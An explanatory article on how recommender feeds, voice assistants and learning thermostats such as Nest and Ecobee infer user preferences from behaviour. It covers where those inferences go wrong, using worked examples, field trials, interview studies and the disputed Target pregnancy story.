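# Preference Learning Failures in Recommender Systems, Assistants and Smart Home Devices

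## How consumer products infer what people want

Many consumer products adapt to people through software that records their behaviour, infers preferences from it and acts on those inferences, usually without asking anyone. A video app picks the next clip based on earlier ones, a smart speaker answers a vague request with something its owner has asked for before, and a learning thermostat builds a schedule from how a household turns its dial. In a feed or a shop, engineers call this software a recommender system.

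The inference can fail even when the records are accurate. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes a software designer in California who owned a Nest, the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. He was pleased with it in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to visit, and the family turned the temperature down for her. By his account, the thermostat then began using the cooler setting every day. It had recorded the temperature and time correctly, but had no record that the family had a guest.

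Some of these errors occur because behaviour is limited evidence of what people want. Others may have more to do with what a company earns by interpreting behaviour in a particular way. Distinguishing the two kinds of error requires some specific terms.

Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records without asking, such as a turn of the dial, a click, a purchase or the minutes someone spends on a video. Explicit feedback is what a person deliberately tells a system about their wishes, through a star rating, a survey answer or a press on "not interested". *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback* (Jannach, Lerche and Zanker, 2018) treats the two as a continuum. For example, someone who "likes" a news article gives an opinion of it and also, without meaning to, some evidence of their interest in its topic.

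Implicit and explicit feedback are kinds of data, and economists have a parallel pair of terms for the conclusions people draw from data. Revealed preference is what an observer infers someone wants from what they chose or did, and stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. Most products that learn from implicit feedback assume that behaviour reveals preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) find this assumption throughout the user models behind online platforms and consider it mistaken.

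### From a recorded act to a new record

A system records something, treats it as a sign of preference, combines it with other signs, acts, and then records how the person responds.

The data a product records limits what it can infer about people's preferences. A feed can log every click, comment and share, and how long a post stays on the screen. A voice assistant has the words it picked up, the time and the account. According to Yang and Newman, the early Nest thermostat learned only from changes to the controls, not from who was at home, how active they were or how hot it was outside. If a product doesn't record that a guest is present, its later steps can't take the guest into account.

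Next comes interpretation. A long viewing time may mean that someone is interested, but Jannach and colleagues note that it may equally mean they are struggling to understand the thing, or have wandered off. A run of requests for lullabies tells a voice assistant something about the household and rather little about the account holder's taste in music. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, handled this problem in a recommender for television by separating preference from confidence. They let r stand for the number of times a viewer watched a show in full, so that 70 percent of one showing gives r = 0.7. Any r above zero counts as a preference for the show, and zero counts as no preference. A second number expresses confidence in that reading:

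c = 1 + αr

Hu and colleagues calculate the confidence that a viewer likes a show by multiplying the number of showings watched by a constant, α, and adding 1. With α set to 40, which worked well in their experiments, watching 70 percent of one showing gives a confidence of 29. A show the viewer never watched gets "no preference" with a confidence of only 1, since the viewer may not have known it existed. This is a sensible way to treat uncertain data, but it relies only on the amount of viewing. Hu and colleagues mention the viewer who is asleep in front of the set. If someone sleeps through two full showings, the confidence that they like the show rises to 81.

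A feed then has to combine many signs into one order. It does so with a ranking score, the number by which it sorts items, and the general formula is short:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of that action)

The sum runs over all the actions a user might take on the item. X (2026), in the documentation for its published feed code, gives the formula in this form and lists fifteen actions, from likes, replies and time spent on a post to blocking, muting and reporting. Those last three carry negative weights. Most of the actions in such a sum are forms of engagement, meaning measured use of a service: clicks, reactions, comments, shares, viewing time and return visits. (Specialists often keep return visits apart under the name "retention", because they describe a user's relation to the whole service and not to one item.)

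In an example with invented numbers, the formula gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a report −50. A friend's garden photograph has a 10 percent chance of a like, a 1 percent chance of a comment and no chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An argumentative political post has a 4 percent chance of a like, a 5 percent chance of a comment and a 0.2 percent chance of a report. It scores 0.04 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.44 and ranks above the photograph, whether or not the comments are friendly.

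A machine-learning model estimates the probabilities in the formula from past behaviour. At Facebook, people set the weights by hand, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). They once gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like. So a feed can predict its users' actions very accurately and still rank posts badly if someone has given the wrong action too much weight.

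Thermostats and voice assistants also combine several signs of what people want, though less visibly. Nest did not publish the details of its method, and several of the owners Yang and Newman interviewed suspected that the thermostat simply memorised their adjustments. A voice assistant has to use both the words of a request and the account's history to choose the most likely meaning.

How much harm an error does depends on what the system does next. Feeds are wrong nearly all the time. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users engage with less than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. Few people mind, because they can quickly scroll past a bad guess. But a thermostat that guesses wrong changes the temperature of the whole house, and a voice assistant with access to a payment card can buy something. Designers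 can reduce the harm by having the product suggest instead of act. In Google's *Behind the scenes with the new Nest Thermostat*, engineers describe a later model that recommends small changes to the schedule and waits for the owner to press "yes".

Finally, the system learns from the user's response. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which people's behaviour produces data, the data train the algorithm, the algorithm decides what people see, and what they see shapes their behaviour. People can only click on what a feed shows them, and they click more on items near the top. A family that puts up with the wrong temperature, or lets the wrong song play to the end, gives the product no correction to learn from.

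### Why companies watch more than they ask

The most obvious reason to infer preferences from behavior rather than ratings is that there is much more data. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan gives the example of someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average 20 seconds and skipping half of them. That person leaves a record of over half a million videos. Hardly anyone would rate a thousand. The essay also quotes YouTube researchers who chose in 2016 to train on completed views, although the site had thumbs and surveys, because it had "orders of magnitude more" implicit history. Volkovs and Yu observe in *Effective Latent Models for Binary Feedback in Recommender Systems* that implicit feedback also tends to cost less to collect, since the user does no extra work.

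A company can measure engagement with every post within seconds. It may sincerely want its users to be glad of the service a year from now, but it has no good way to trace that outcome back to a single post.

Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies tune their feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers. It is well established that ranking affects how much people use a platform. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from industry and universities, cites experiments from 2020 in which some users received a roughly chronological feed. Over three months, their time on Facebook fell by 20 percent on average, and on Instagram by 10 percent.

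Explicit feedback is also imperfect. Jannach and colleagues point out that many people rate a film on its quality, when it would be more useful to know whether they enjoyed it, and that their behaviour may then be a better guide.

### What counts as a misinference

A misinference is a wrong conclusion about what a user wants, drawn from correctly recorded data. The cooled house in California is an example. The family turned the dial and wanted the house cooler, but only for one person and for a short time.

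A malfunction differs from a misinference because the data are wrong. Another Nest owner in Yang and Newman's study was working at home when the temperature rose to about 80 degrees because the thermostat had switched to its energy-saving "away" mode. The error was in detecting his presence, not in inferring his preferences. Likewise, a voice assistant that mishears a name has malfunctioned, while one that recognizes a child's request correctly but attributes it to the parent's tastes has made a misinference.

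Companies can also infer correctly and use the result against the person. The usual example is Target, an American retail chain that built a model to predict which shoppers were pregnant. An unnamed executive told The New York Times for *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012) that some women reacted badly to offers of baby products, so Target began printing an advertisement for a lawn mower next to the diapers to make the selection look random. If the woman was pregnant, the inference was right, and the complaint is that Target hid its targeting from her.

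The hardest distinction to make is between a misinference and a change of mind. Jannach and colleagues mention two online shoppers, one who is later disappointed with a purchase and one who bought the item for a friend. The disappointed shopper wanted the item at the time, so a system that inferred interest from the purchase was correct. A system that offers the gift-buyer more of the same has wrongly inferred interest. The two purchase records look identical, so counts of misinference based on purchase data alone are questionable.

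### How strong the evidence is

Documented failures rest on very different kinds of evidence. Roughly from strongest to weakest:

- Randomised experiments assign users by chance to different versions of a product, so that a difference in outcomes can be put down to the version. They answer narrow questions well. They miss harms that fall on everybody at once, because the comparison group suffers those too.
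- Audits come from outside researchers, who collect what a product shows to real or scripted accounts. An audit can establish what the product does, less often why.
- Leaked documents are candid and can hold numbers that a company would not publish. They are also a selection, and they stop at some date. The Facebook papers that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed contain little from after the first half of 2020.
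- Interviews explain how a failure unfolded in somebody's home, but give no idea how common it is. Yang and Newman spoke to 23 people in 19 households. In 18 of those the main user was a man, and most participants were keen on technology.
- Company statements are good evidence of how engineers designed a product and poor evidence of how well it works. Even published code leaves gaps: Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* notes the absence of information about the training data and about the final model that X built into its feed.
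- Single anecdotes establish, at most, that something happened once.

The order shifts with the question. For finding out which weights Facebook used, a leaked table beats any experiment.

The best-known anecdote about inferred preferences comes from Target's pregnancy model. According to The New York Times, the statistician Andrew Pole studied women on Target's baby registry and found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, that together yielded a pregnancy score and an approximate due date. The newspaper reported that about a year later, a man walked into a store outside Minneapolis, furious that his daughter, who was still in high school, had received coupons for cribs and baby clothes. When the manager phoned some days later to apologise again, the father apologised instead and said she was due in August. Forbes retold the story under a headline saying that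 Target had known before the father did, and it spread worldwide.

Target's pregnancy prediction model is reasonably well documented. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) quotes Eric Siegel, who invited Pole to speak at an industry conference in 2010 and heard him describe the project there. The account of the conversation in the store comes only from an unnamed employee who took part in it. Target told the reporter that "almost all of your statements contain inaccurate information" but declined to say which.

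Even if the scene took place, it does not show that the coupons came from the model. In the AI Incident Database's *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), a critic observes that a retailer mailing maternity coupons at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers whose fathers did not know. One correct prediction also cannot show how accurate the model was, since nobody counted the pregnant customers it missed or the others it wrongly flagged. Siegel adds that Target disguised its baby offers, so a father should not have noticed them in a mailer from the project. That argument holds only if Target had begun disguising the offers by then, and the original article does not give a date.

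Even Target's reason for placing lawn mower ads among its baby offers is disputed. Piatetsky quotes Kaiser Fung's explanation that Target mixed the offers because it knew many of the women on its list were not pregnant. If Fung is right, the mixing was a hedge against wrong guesses, and the case is a much less clear example of a company covertly using a correct inference, which is how it is usually cited.

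Retellings of the Target pregnancy prediction story have added details. D3 at Harvard's *Target Using Predictive Analytics to Increase Value Capture* gives the daughter's age as 16, but the original article mentions only "high school". AI Incident Database's *Target pregnancy prediction algorithm* places the family in Atlanta, but in the original article Atlanta is the home of a fictional shopper a Target employee used as an example.

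## Learning thermostats that took exceptions for habits

A learning thermostat has less to infer than a recommender for a feed or a shop, because it needs only the temperature a household wants at each hour of the week. But it also has little data to learn from. A Nest executive quoted in MIT Technology Review's *EmTech* (2014) said that owners touched the device 1.6 times a day on average.

The first Nest thermostat went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Its Auto-Schedule feature built a temperature schedule from the changes people made. Auto-Away switched to an energy-saving temperature when the house seemed empty.

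### From dial turns to a schedule

Nest never published the exact algorithm in its product, but it patented a method. *Automated control-schedule acquisition within an intelligent controller* (Matsuoka, Lee and colleagues, 2014) describes one version in detail, although the product may not match it.

In that version, the thermostat starts with an almost empty schedule, for example a single cooling setting of 80°F at 8 a.m. each day. It carries out every turn of the dial at once and records it. Shortly before midnight, it revises the schedule in three steps:

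1. It groups settings made within 30 minutes of each other and replaces each group with one setting, which takes the time of the first and the temperature of the last. So 76°F at 7:30 and 72°F at 7:40 become 72°F at 7:30.
2. It copies the result to similar days. A change made on a Tuesday goes onto every weekday.
3. It deletes older settings that fall within an hour of the new ones, and any that differ from the setting before them by a degree or less.

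Matsuoka and colleagues call this first phase "aggressive" learning. It lasts at least two days and continues until the owner has changed settings in ten separate hours. After that, the thermostat applies a dial turn to other days only if that turn resembles one from the day before or from the same day a week earlier.

Google bought Nest in 2014, and Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, a help page for the older models, gives similar rules. After about a week, the thermostat needs two similar changes before it alters the schedule:

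| Similar changes on | Days the thermostat rewrites |
|---|---|
| Two weekdays in a row | Monday to Friday |
| The same day two weeks running | That day every week |
| Saturday and Sunday | Both weekend days |
| A weekday and a weekend day in a row | All seven days |

People can also type temperatures directly into the schedule. In the patented method, a typed entry can override nearby dial turns, and the software does not copy it to other days. Explicit feedback therefore takes priority over implicit feedback, but someone who is too hot usually wants to turn the dial, not edit a schedule.

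### A guest week in numbers

A much simpler learner shows how a short visit can have a lasting effect. It is an illustration and not Nest's algorithm. Suppose that a thermostat stores one evening temperature and updates it each night:

new setting = old setting + 0.3 × (observed − old setting)

"Observed" is the temperature the household chose that evening. The family likes 76°F in summer. A guest who dislikes heat stays for three days, and each evening the family turns the dial to 72°F.

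| Evening of the visit | Observed | Setting after the update |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72°F | 74.8°F |
| Second | 72°F | 73.96°F |
| Third | 72°F | 73.37°F |

After the guest goes home, if nobody touches the dial, the learner gets no new observation and the setting stays at 73.37°F indefinitely. Counting an untouched dial as a sign of satisfaction doesn't help, because "observed" then equals the thermostat's own setting, so the difference is zero and the setting doesn't change. If the software also tracks its confidence, as many learning systems do, its confidence in the wrong temperature increases each evening that nobody touches the dial.

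The family can correct the thermostat, but this takes longer than the visit did. If they turn the dial back to 76°F each evening, the learned setting reaches 74.16, 74.71 and 75.10 after the first three evenings, and comes within half a degree of 76 only after the fifth.

A learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.3 would make the mistake smaller, because the visit would lower the setting only to 74.92°F. But if the family had come to prefer 72°F, the thermostat would take 20 days to get within half a degree of it, instead of six. No learning rate solves this problem, because a three-day visit and the first three days of a lasting change produce identical records.

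Under Nest's published rules, a new setting replaces the old one instead of gradually shifting it, so the error can be larger. If a guest arrives on a Friday and the family sets 72°F that evening and the next, the thermostat applies 72°F to all seven days. The family then has to make two similar corrections to get its old temperature back.

Matsuoka and colleagues recognised that some changes are temporary, and expected that with enough history the controller could increasingly tell them apart from lasting ones. This should work for a single unusual evening, but a guest who stays for a week produces a pattern as regular as a resident's.

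### What owners reported

Yang and Newman conducted their interviews between February and September 2012. Ten of the 19 households also kept diaries for three weeks, noting when they came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they felt about it. They sent weekly screenshots of the thermostat's schedule, so the researchers could compare what it had learned with what people had done.

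The paper reports opinions on the Nest's learning from 17 of its 23 participants. Nine said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight said it did not. Yang and Newman call the nine "more than half", which is true of the 17 but not of all 23. Many of the satisfied owners kept regular hours or a steady temperature, which are the easiest patterns to learn.

The California family with the pregnant visitor was a harder case. The owner said "we don't live by the clock" and complained that he couldn't train the thermostat to make different assumptions. He had no convenient way to mark the cooler setting as temporary. Yang and Newman later proposed a way to do this.

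Others found the thermostat too slow to respond. An interaction designer called it "arrogant" because it did not keep to a temperature chosen for the evening. The paper doesn't establish why, but the thermostat may have moved to the next setting on its schedule. The patent also includes an optional variant in which a temperature set with the dial lasts at most two hours, so that owners change the temperature more often and the thermostat learns faster, but there is no evidence that this owner's thermostat used it. In any case, making the thermostat more sensitive to please the designer would have made things worse for the family in California.

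Some owners changed their own behaviour to suit the thermostat. A man in Minnesota adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun. He found the resulting schedule "all over the map", erased it, and from then on made no more than three changes a day. This probably gave him a tidier schedule, but it also made his dial turns a worse record of his comfort. If he put up with a warm evening to protect the schedule, the thermostat could not learn that he was warm. Later he deleted some temporary changes that the Nest had stored, and it stopped learning altogether, which he thought was probably his own fault.

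The sample was affluent, mostly male and mostly technical, and the researchers found some participants by contacting people who had posted publicly about their Nest. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. If software developers couldn't work out what the thermostat was doing, most other people would probably struggle too. But enthusiasts who play with the dial give the software messier data than an ordinary household would. Eight of the ten diary households had owned their Nest for less than three weeks when they began, so their diaries mostly cover the period when the thermostat learned fastest.

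### Sensing who is home

Auto-Away relied on a motion sensor in the wall unit. If the sensor detected no movement for about two hours, the thermostat treated the house as empty, even if someone was working in another room.

This happened to the man whose house reached about 80°F while he was working there. He was a software developer in Arizona who lived alone. He turned the temperature down to 73°F, switched Auto-Away off, and then walked past the thermostat once an hour for six hours to make sure it registered him. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day in his empty house. He regretted switching Auto-Away off but didn't trust it enough to switch it back on.

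The opposite error was also common. Four of the ten diary households sometimes wasted energy because Auto-Away did not start when they went out. The designer who had called the thermostat arrogant found that the feature had failed for several days during the hottest week.

Owners often couldn't tell what kind of error they had. An optometrist in Texas noticed that Auto-Away rarely came on any more. At first he suspected that he and his wife had taught it not to by pressing the dial too often to show they were still there. Months later, he concluded that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement.

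Ordinary software faults could look much like learning errors. A writer for Fortune (2016) had a Nest that sometimes raised the heat from 68°F to 76°F in the middle of the night, a problem that affected a small group of customers. Another fault drained the thermostat's battery and left a New York Times writer with a cold house. Neither case shows that the thermostat had inferred the wrong preference. Some complaints can't be classified at all. The usability specialist Kara Pernice, quoted by adamg (2015) in *Local UI expert now hates her Nest thermostat*, set her heating to 66°F, and the next day the house fell to 50°F for no reason she could discover. The cause could have been a learned setting, a false "away" or a fault, so the number of complaints about learning thermostats is a poor measure of how often they misjudge preferences.

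### Nest's redesign

In November 2014, Nest Labs released a new version of its learning software. *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), the white paper that explains it, addresses several of the same complaints as Yang and Newman, though it does not cite them.

The paper also describes trials from before the first Nest went on sale. Some thermostats saved energy by lowering the temperature to one the owner had never chosen, and people disliked this. Others came with a ready-made schedule, which people over-adjusted, and they ended up wasting more energy than if they had started with none. Nest therefore decided to start with a blank schedule and use only temperatures the customer had selected.

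The redesigned software used more evidence, including the room temperature, whether anyone was home, and the times when nobody touched the dial, which Nest Labs took as "indicating satisfaction with the current temperature". It also responded more readily to changes after the first few weeks. In one example, an owner who had preferred 72°F at 9 a.m. in December later turned the dial to 69°F repeatedly. The new software captured this change, which the old software would have missed.

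Nest Labs says the software picks up "consistent and intentional" changes, which should help people whose routines have changed. It may not help a family with a guest, because turning the temperature down every evening for a visitor is also consistent and intentional.

The paper's energy figures come from simulations, which show savings of 23.1 percent for cooling and 19.5 percent for heating compared with keeping each home constantly near the comfortable end of its owner's range. Engineers ran the old and new algorithms on four weeks of real dial turns from owners who had switched Auto-Schedule off soon after installing the thermostat. This choice makes sense because these owners were not reacting to a learned schedule. But they also never lived with the simulated schedules, so the results can't show whether they would have liked them.

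Nest Labs tested comfort separately, in a six-week field trial in late summer. It told all participants they were getting a new version of Auto-Schedule, but gave half of them the old one.

| Result | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature adjustments per user | 33.31 | 30.74 |
| Schedule edits per user | 1.69 | 1.16 |
| Preferred the "new" version | 36% | 46% |
| Preferred the previous version | 14% | 16% |
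| No preference | 50% | 38% |

The new software saved each user about one turn of the dial every 16 days. Schedule edits fell by 31 percent, or about half an edit per person over the whole trial. The paper doesn't give the number of participants or any margins of error, so these differences could be due to chance.

Eighty-three percent of participants answered the survey. More than a third of the comparison group, who still had the old software, said they preferred the new version, which they had never used. The ten-point difference between the groups is therefore a better measure of the improvement than the 46 percent.

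Nest Labs interprets the drop in adjustments as evidence that the new schedules fit people better. This relies on the same assumption as the software, that people who leave the dial alone are content, and people were asked about that only in the survey.

### What an untouched dial can mean

When someone leaves the thermostat alone, that is some evidence that they are comfortable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that comfortable people leave the dial alone in 98 percent of hours and uncomfortable people in 70 percent. One hour without an adjustment then multiplies the odds that someone is comfortable by 98/70, or 1.4. If the software treats ten such hours as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by about 29.

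A person who is asleep or out leaves the dial alone at any temperature, so ten hours without an adjustment from them give no information about the temperature they prefer. The same is nearly true of someone who has given up correcting the thermostat. The hours are also not independent, because whatever kept a person from adjusting the dial in the first hour probably still does in the tenth.

A learning thermostat can ignore the hours when nobody is home only if it can detect them. If it fails to detect that a family has left, the lack of adjustments looks the same as when everyone is home and happy with the temperature.

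People also put up with temperatures they don't like. One of Yang and Newman's participants used to wear a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, because she found her old thermostat too confusing to adjust. *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, by Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, describes a woman with a manual thermostat who normally turned the heating up from 64°F to 70°F when she got home in winter. Once she forgot, and realised only after her husband had remarked on the cold two days in a row. Software that took the lack of adjustments as approval would have concluded that the couple liked 64°F.

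The same paper reports a follow-up in August and September 2013, when Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 people from nine of the original households, 12 to 21 months after they had installed the Nest. Most now used it only to change the temperature directly, and many couldn't remember when they had last looked at the schedule. In four of the nine households, people were surprised to learn that the Nest was not doing what they thought it was doing.

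One of them, the software developer in Arizona, said that the thermostat didn't need him to "babysit it", but his records showed that it had been cooling his empty house at weekends. His "away" temperature was 80°F, although on ordinary days he let the house warm to 85°F while he was out. In another household, a woman said that the Nest sensed when the family was home and knew what temperature they liked. Her husband then discovered that one of their two thermostats had no schedule.

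These owners had been quiet because they assumed everything was working, and they found the problems only because the researchers asked them to look. Nine households are too few to show how common this is. Some of the others may have been quiet for the reason Nest Labs supposed. One owner in Texas said he had stopped thinking about the thermostat because it had learned "pretty well" what his household liked.

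Designers still treat inaction as a sign of comfort. BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* describes a system for buildings that makes small temperature changes and then checks whether anyone adjusts the thermostat. If nobody does, it counts the occupants as comfortable. Small changes are less likely to bother people, but people are also less likely to correct them when they are wrong.

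### What current thermostats learn and suggest

The fourth-generation Nest, released in 2024, has a different learning feature called Smart Schedule. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the feature learns preferred temperatures from people's adjustments. It also uses the motion sensor or the owner's phone location to change the timing of sleep temperatures and add energy-saving periods.

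Google's *9 new things about the Nest Learning Thermostat* says that the new model comes with a starting schedule, an approach Nest rejected after its early trials. The results of those trials may no longer apply, since Google has had years of data to write a better schedule.

Owners can set Smart Schedule to Automatic, Suggestions or Off. In Automatic mode, the thermostat changes the schedule and sends a notification. In Suggestions mode, it sends each proposed change to the owner to accept or reject. This is safer for a family with a guest, because the family keeps its old schedule if it ignores the message. But a family whose habits have changed may also ignore the message, and the follow-up interviews suggest that many people stop paying attention to a thermostat within a year or so.

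Google also lets owners erase everything Smart Schedule has learned about their preferred temperatures, and recommends this when a routine changes significantly. Its instructions don't mention a way to exclude a single adjustment or a week when a guest was staying.

Many older Nests still use Auto-Schedule, which is on by default. For owners who don't want it, BGR's *The Google Nest Learning Feature Isn't For Everyone* explains how to clear a learned schedule and set one by hand. Google's latest improvements are to other features. Schenck (2026), in *Google Home app will show estimated Nest Thermostat energy savings next month*, reports that Nest thermostats will soon work with compatible remote thermometers that use Matter, a shared smart-home standard. These thermometers can measure a bedroom's temperature but can't detect whether the person sleeping there is a guest.

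Ecobee, a Canadian competitor, separates suggestions from automatic actions differently. Its Schedule Assistant compares the household's schedule with the times when sensors detect people at home (VentureBeat, 2019). ecobee says it recommends updates when routines change. Because the comparison is based on when people are home, a guest who likes a cooler house would affect it only if they were there when the family was usually out.

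Ecobee's thermostats act automatically when a house seems empty. Before 2019, they took two hours to register that everyone had left, and an update that year cut this to as little as one, according to APH Networks' *Ecobee adds more smarts to its connected thermostats*. The shorter wait starts saving energy sooner, but it also makes the thermostat more likely to treat someone who sits still for an hour and a half as absent. Remote sensors in other rooms reduce this risk if the person is within range of one.

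More recently, in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues analysed records from Ecobee thermostats in California from 2017 to 2025 and identified five patterns of use. They argue that current models of energy demand assume idealised behaviour and overlook how much people vary in scheduling and overriding their systems. Records like these can show how often people override a schedule, which interviews in 19 households could not. But they don't show whether someone did so because the schedule was wrong or because a visitor was too hot.

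## One thermostat, several people and a utility company

People who live together usually share one thermostat, and they can disagree about the temperature for years. Some households also share control of the thermostat with an electricity company, which pays them for the right to cut back their air conditioning on hot afternoons.

### Two people and one dial

Suppose one person in a house likes 68°F in winter and another likes 74°F. If they turn the dial equally often, a thermostat that averages their settings learns 71°F, which is three degrees off for both. This is the best possible setting by one common measure, the sum of squared errors, which is 9 + 9 = 18 at 71°F but 0 + 36 = 36 at either person's favourite temperature. However, if neither can stand being more than two degrees off, 71°F makes both uncomfortable, while 68°F would make only one uncomfortable.

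If one person uses the dial more, the average setting moves towards the temperature that person chooses. Six turns to 68°F and two to 74°F average 69.5°F. A thermostat that adopts any change repeated two days in a row, roughly as the Nest does, would tend to end up at 68°F.

It is tempting to conclude that the person who turned the dial six times cares more about the temperature. But the count depends on two things:

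turns of the dial = times uncomfortable × share of those times the person adjusts the dial

Three quite different households can therefore produce the same weekly record (the numbers are invented):

| Household | Turns to 68°F | Turns to 74°F |
|---|---|---|
| Two people who adjust the dial whenever they are uncomfortable | 6 × 100% = 6 | 2 × 100% = 2 |
| Two people who are uncomfortable equally often, one of whom mostly puts up with it | 10 × 60% = 6 | 10 × 20% = 2 |
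| One person living alone, who wants 74°F only after swimming | 6 × 100% = 6 | 2 × 100% = 2 |

After a year, each thermostat has recorded 312 turns to 68°F and 104 to 74°F. The extra data give a more reliable estimate of the three-to-one ratio, but the ratio is the same in all three homes. A record of who turned the dial would identify the person living alone. It still wouldn't distinguish between the other two households, because the only way to find out that someone is cold and hasn't done anything about it is to ask.

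### Arguments that don't reach the dial

*Thermostat wars* (Sintov, White and Walpole, 2019) surveyed people in Columbus, Ohio, who lived with at least one other person. Research assistants recruited them door to door in autumn 2017. Every evening for two weeks, participants reported whether anyone had adjusted the thermostat and what the household had said about the temperature. Of the 330 people who signed up, 112 provided enough data to analyse.

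These participants sent in 1,413 diary responses, of which 243 mentioned a discussion about the temperature. The researchers counted 55 agreements, 58 compromises (people disagreed at first and then settled on something) and 31 conflicts (people still disagreed at the end). Participants described many of the other discussions too vaguely for the researchers to classify them.

Sintov and colleagues found fewer thermostat adjustments on days with a conflict, though they had expected more. After they accounted for whether anyone in the home was uncomfortable, the odds of an adjustment were about a quarter as high on days with a conflict as on other days. On days with an agreement or a compromise, the odds were more than twice as high. The conflict figure is based on at most 31 cases, so it is imprecise, but it suggests that thermostat adjustments mostly reflect disagreements people have resolved.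 Sintov told Inverse that in some conflicts one member of the household "seemed to act as somewhat of a 'thermostat dictator'". A learning thermostat in such a home would learn that person's preferences and get little evidence that anyone objected.

Women in the study reported being too hot or too cold on an average of 0.77 days, and men on 0.21. Women were also less likely than men to report agreements and compromises. Sintov and colleagues suggest that women may more often put on a sweater or endure the discomfort, though they had no data to test this. They tried to recruit two people from each home and failed, so they have only one person's account of each discussion. Some of the difference between men and women may therefore come from differences in what they noticed or chose to write down. The participants were also unusually well off and well educated, with 93 percent holding at least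 a bachelor's degree.

The person who sets up a device often has a further advantage. According to *Enabling Multi-user Controls in Smart Home Devices* (Jang, Chhabra and Prasad, 2017), one family member often buys a device and links it to their own account, although the whole home shares it. Most devices then give everyone else either complete access or none. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) examines how people interact in smart homes with several users. *We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021), a survey and interview study of the same subject, calls the person who introduces new functions the "pilot" and the others "passengers". Pilots often gain more control over the devices. If only the pilot has the thermostat's app, the pilot probably also adjusts the temperature more often, because tapping a phone is easier than walking to the thermostat.

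### A trial that found no savings

Like the thermostats, energy researchers usually measure the behaviour of a household and not of the people in it. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments on whether smart thermostats save energy. The experiments tested a Honeywell thermostat that did not learn people's preferred temperatures. Its owners programmed a schedule and could change the temperature at any time, at the thermostat or by phone.

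Recruiters signed up 1,385 Californian households at places such as malls, markets and festivals in 2012 and early 2013. The researchers randomly assigned half the households to receive the thermostat free, and installers managed to fit it in 73 percent of those homes. Over 18 months, the researchers collected more than 16 million hourly records of electricity use and almost 700,000 daily records of gas use.

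They found no detectable saving. They estimated a 0.09 percent decrease in electricity use and a 1.7 percent increase in gas use, neither significantly different from zero. The 95 percent confidence interval for gas excludes the 4.0 percent saving that engineering manuals had predicted. The interval for electricity runs from a saving of about 4 percent to an increase of about 4 percent, so it does not rule out the 1.3 percent saving the manuals predicted. Brandon and colleagues say that one of their estimates also rejects the electricity prediction, but the figures they print for it do not support this.

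To find out why the savings were missing, the researchers examined almost four million thermostat events from 372 of the homes. People had programmed energy-saving schedules, with average settings of about 79°F for cooling and 64°F for heating, compared with the 78°F and 68°F that the US Department of Energy recommends. But they overrode these schedules 1.7 times a day on average, usually to make the house cooler in summer or warmer in winter.

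The schedule and the overrides are both evidence of what a household wants, but they conflict. People may plan to save energy and then change their minds when they feel cold, or one person may write the schedule and another override it. The researchers could not see who made each change, so they could not tell these two explanations apart. A third explanation applies to a small number of homes, where people scheduled a heating temperature of about 55°F every morning and used the override to tell the thermostat when they got home. This makes sense if they never know when that will be.

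The random assignment supports the finding that the thermostats saved little, but it can't show that overrides were the reason. There is some evidence that they were. The tenth of households that overrode their schedules most often used about 32 percent more gas than the comparison group, and households that programmed more settings than the median used 8 percent less. But households chose whether to override or program, and Brandon and colleagues warn against treating these comparisons as causal. A new baby, for example, could increase both overrides and gas use.

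### A trial that found savings

In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) got a much better result from a feature that left less for people to do. They worked with Ecobee in Ontario, where most households pay more for electricity when demand is high. Ecobee's Eco+ software can raise the cooling temperature by one to four degrees when the price is high. Owners set how strongly it acts, from 1 (effectively off) to 5, and the default is 4.

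In August 2019, Ecobee invited the owners of 1,319 randomly chosen thermostats to turn on Eco+, and left another 814 as a comparison group. Only 367 of those invited activated the price feature. Many of the others probably didn't because they didn't know which electricity rate they were on. For those who activated it, the air conditioner ran an estimated 7.3 fewer minutes per hour between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., a reduction of 88 percent. That saved each household between 22 and 29 Canadian cents a day, or roughly C$20 to C$27 over a summer.

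People in the study overrode their thermostats during these hours on about 5 percent of days. Overriding cancelled the effect of Eco+, but it happened too rarely to change the total much. Of the 1,151 households whose settings the researchers tracked until January, 76 turned Eco+ off after trying it. Blonz and colleagues conclude that customers are willing to accept a little discomfort to save money.

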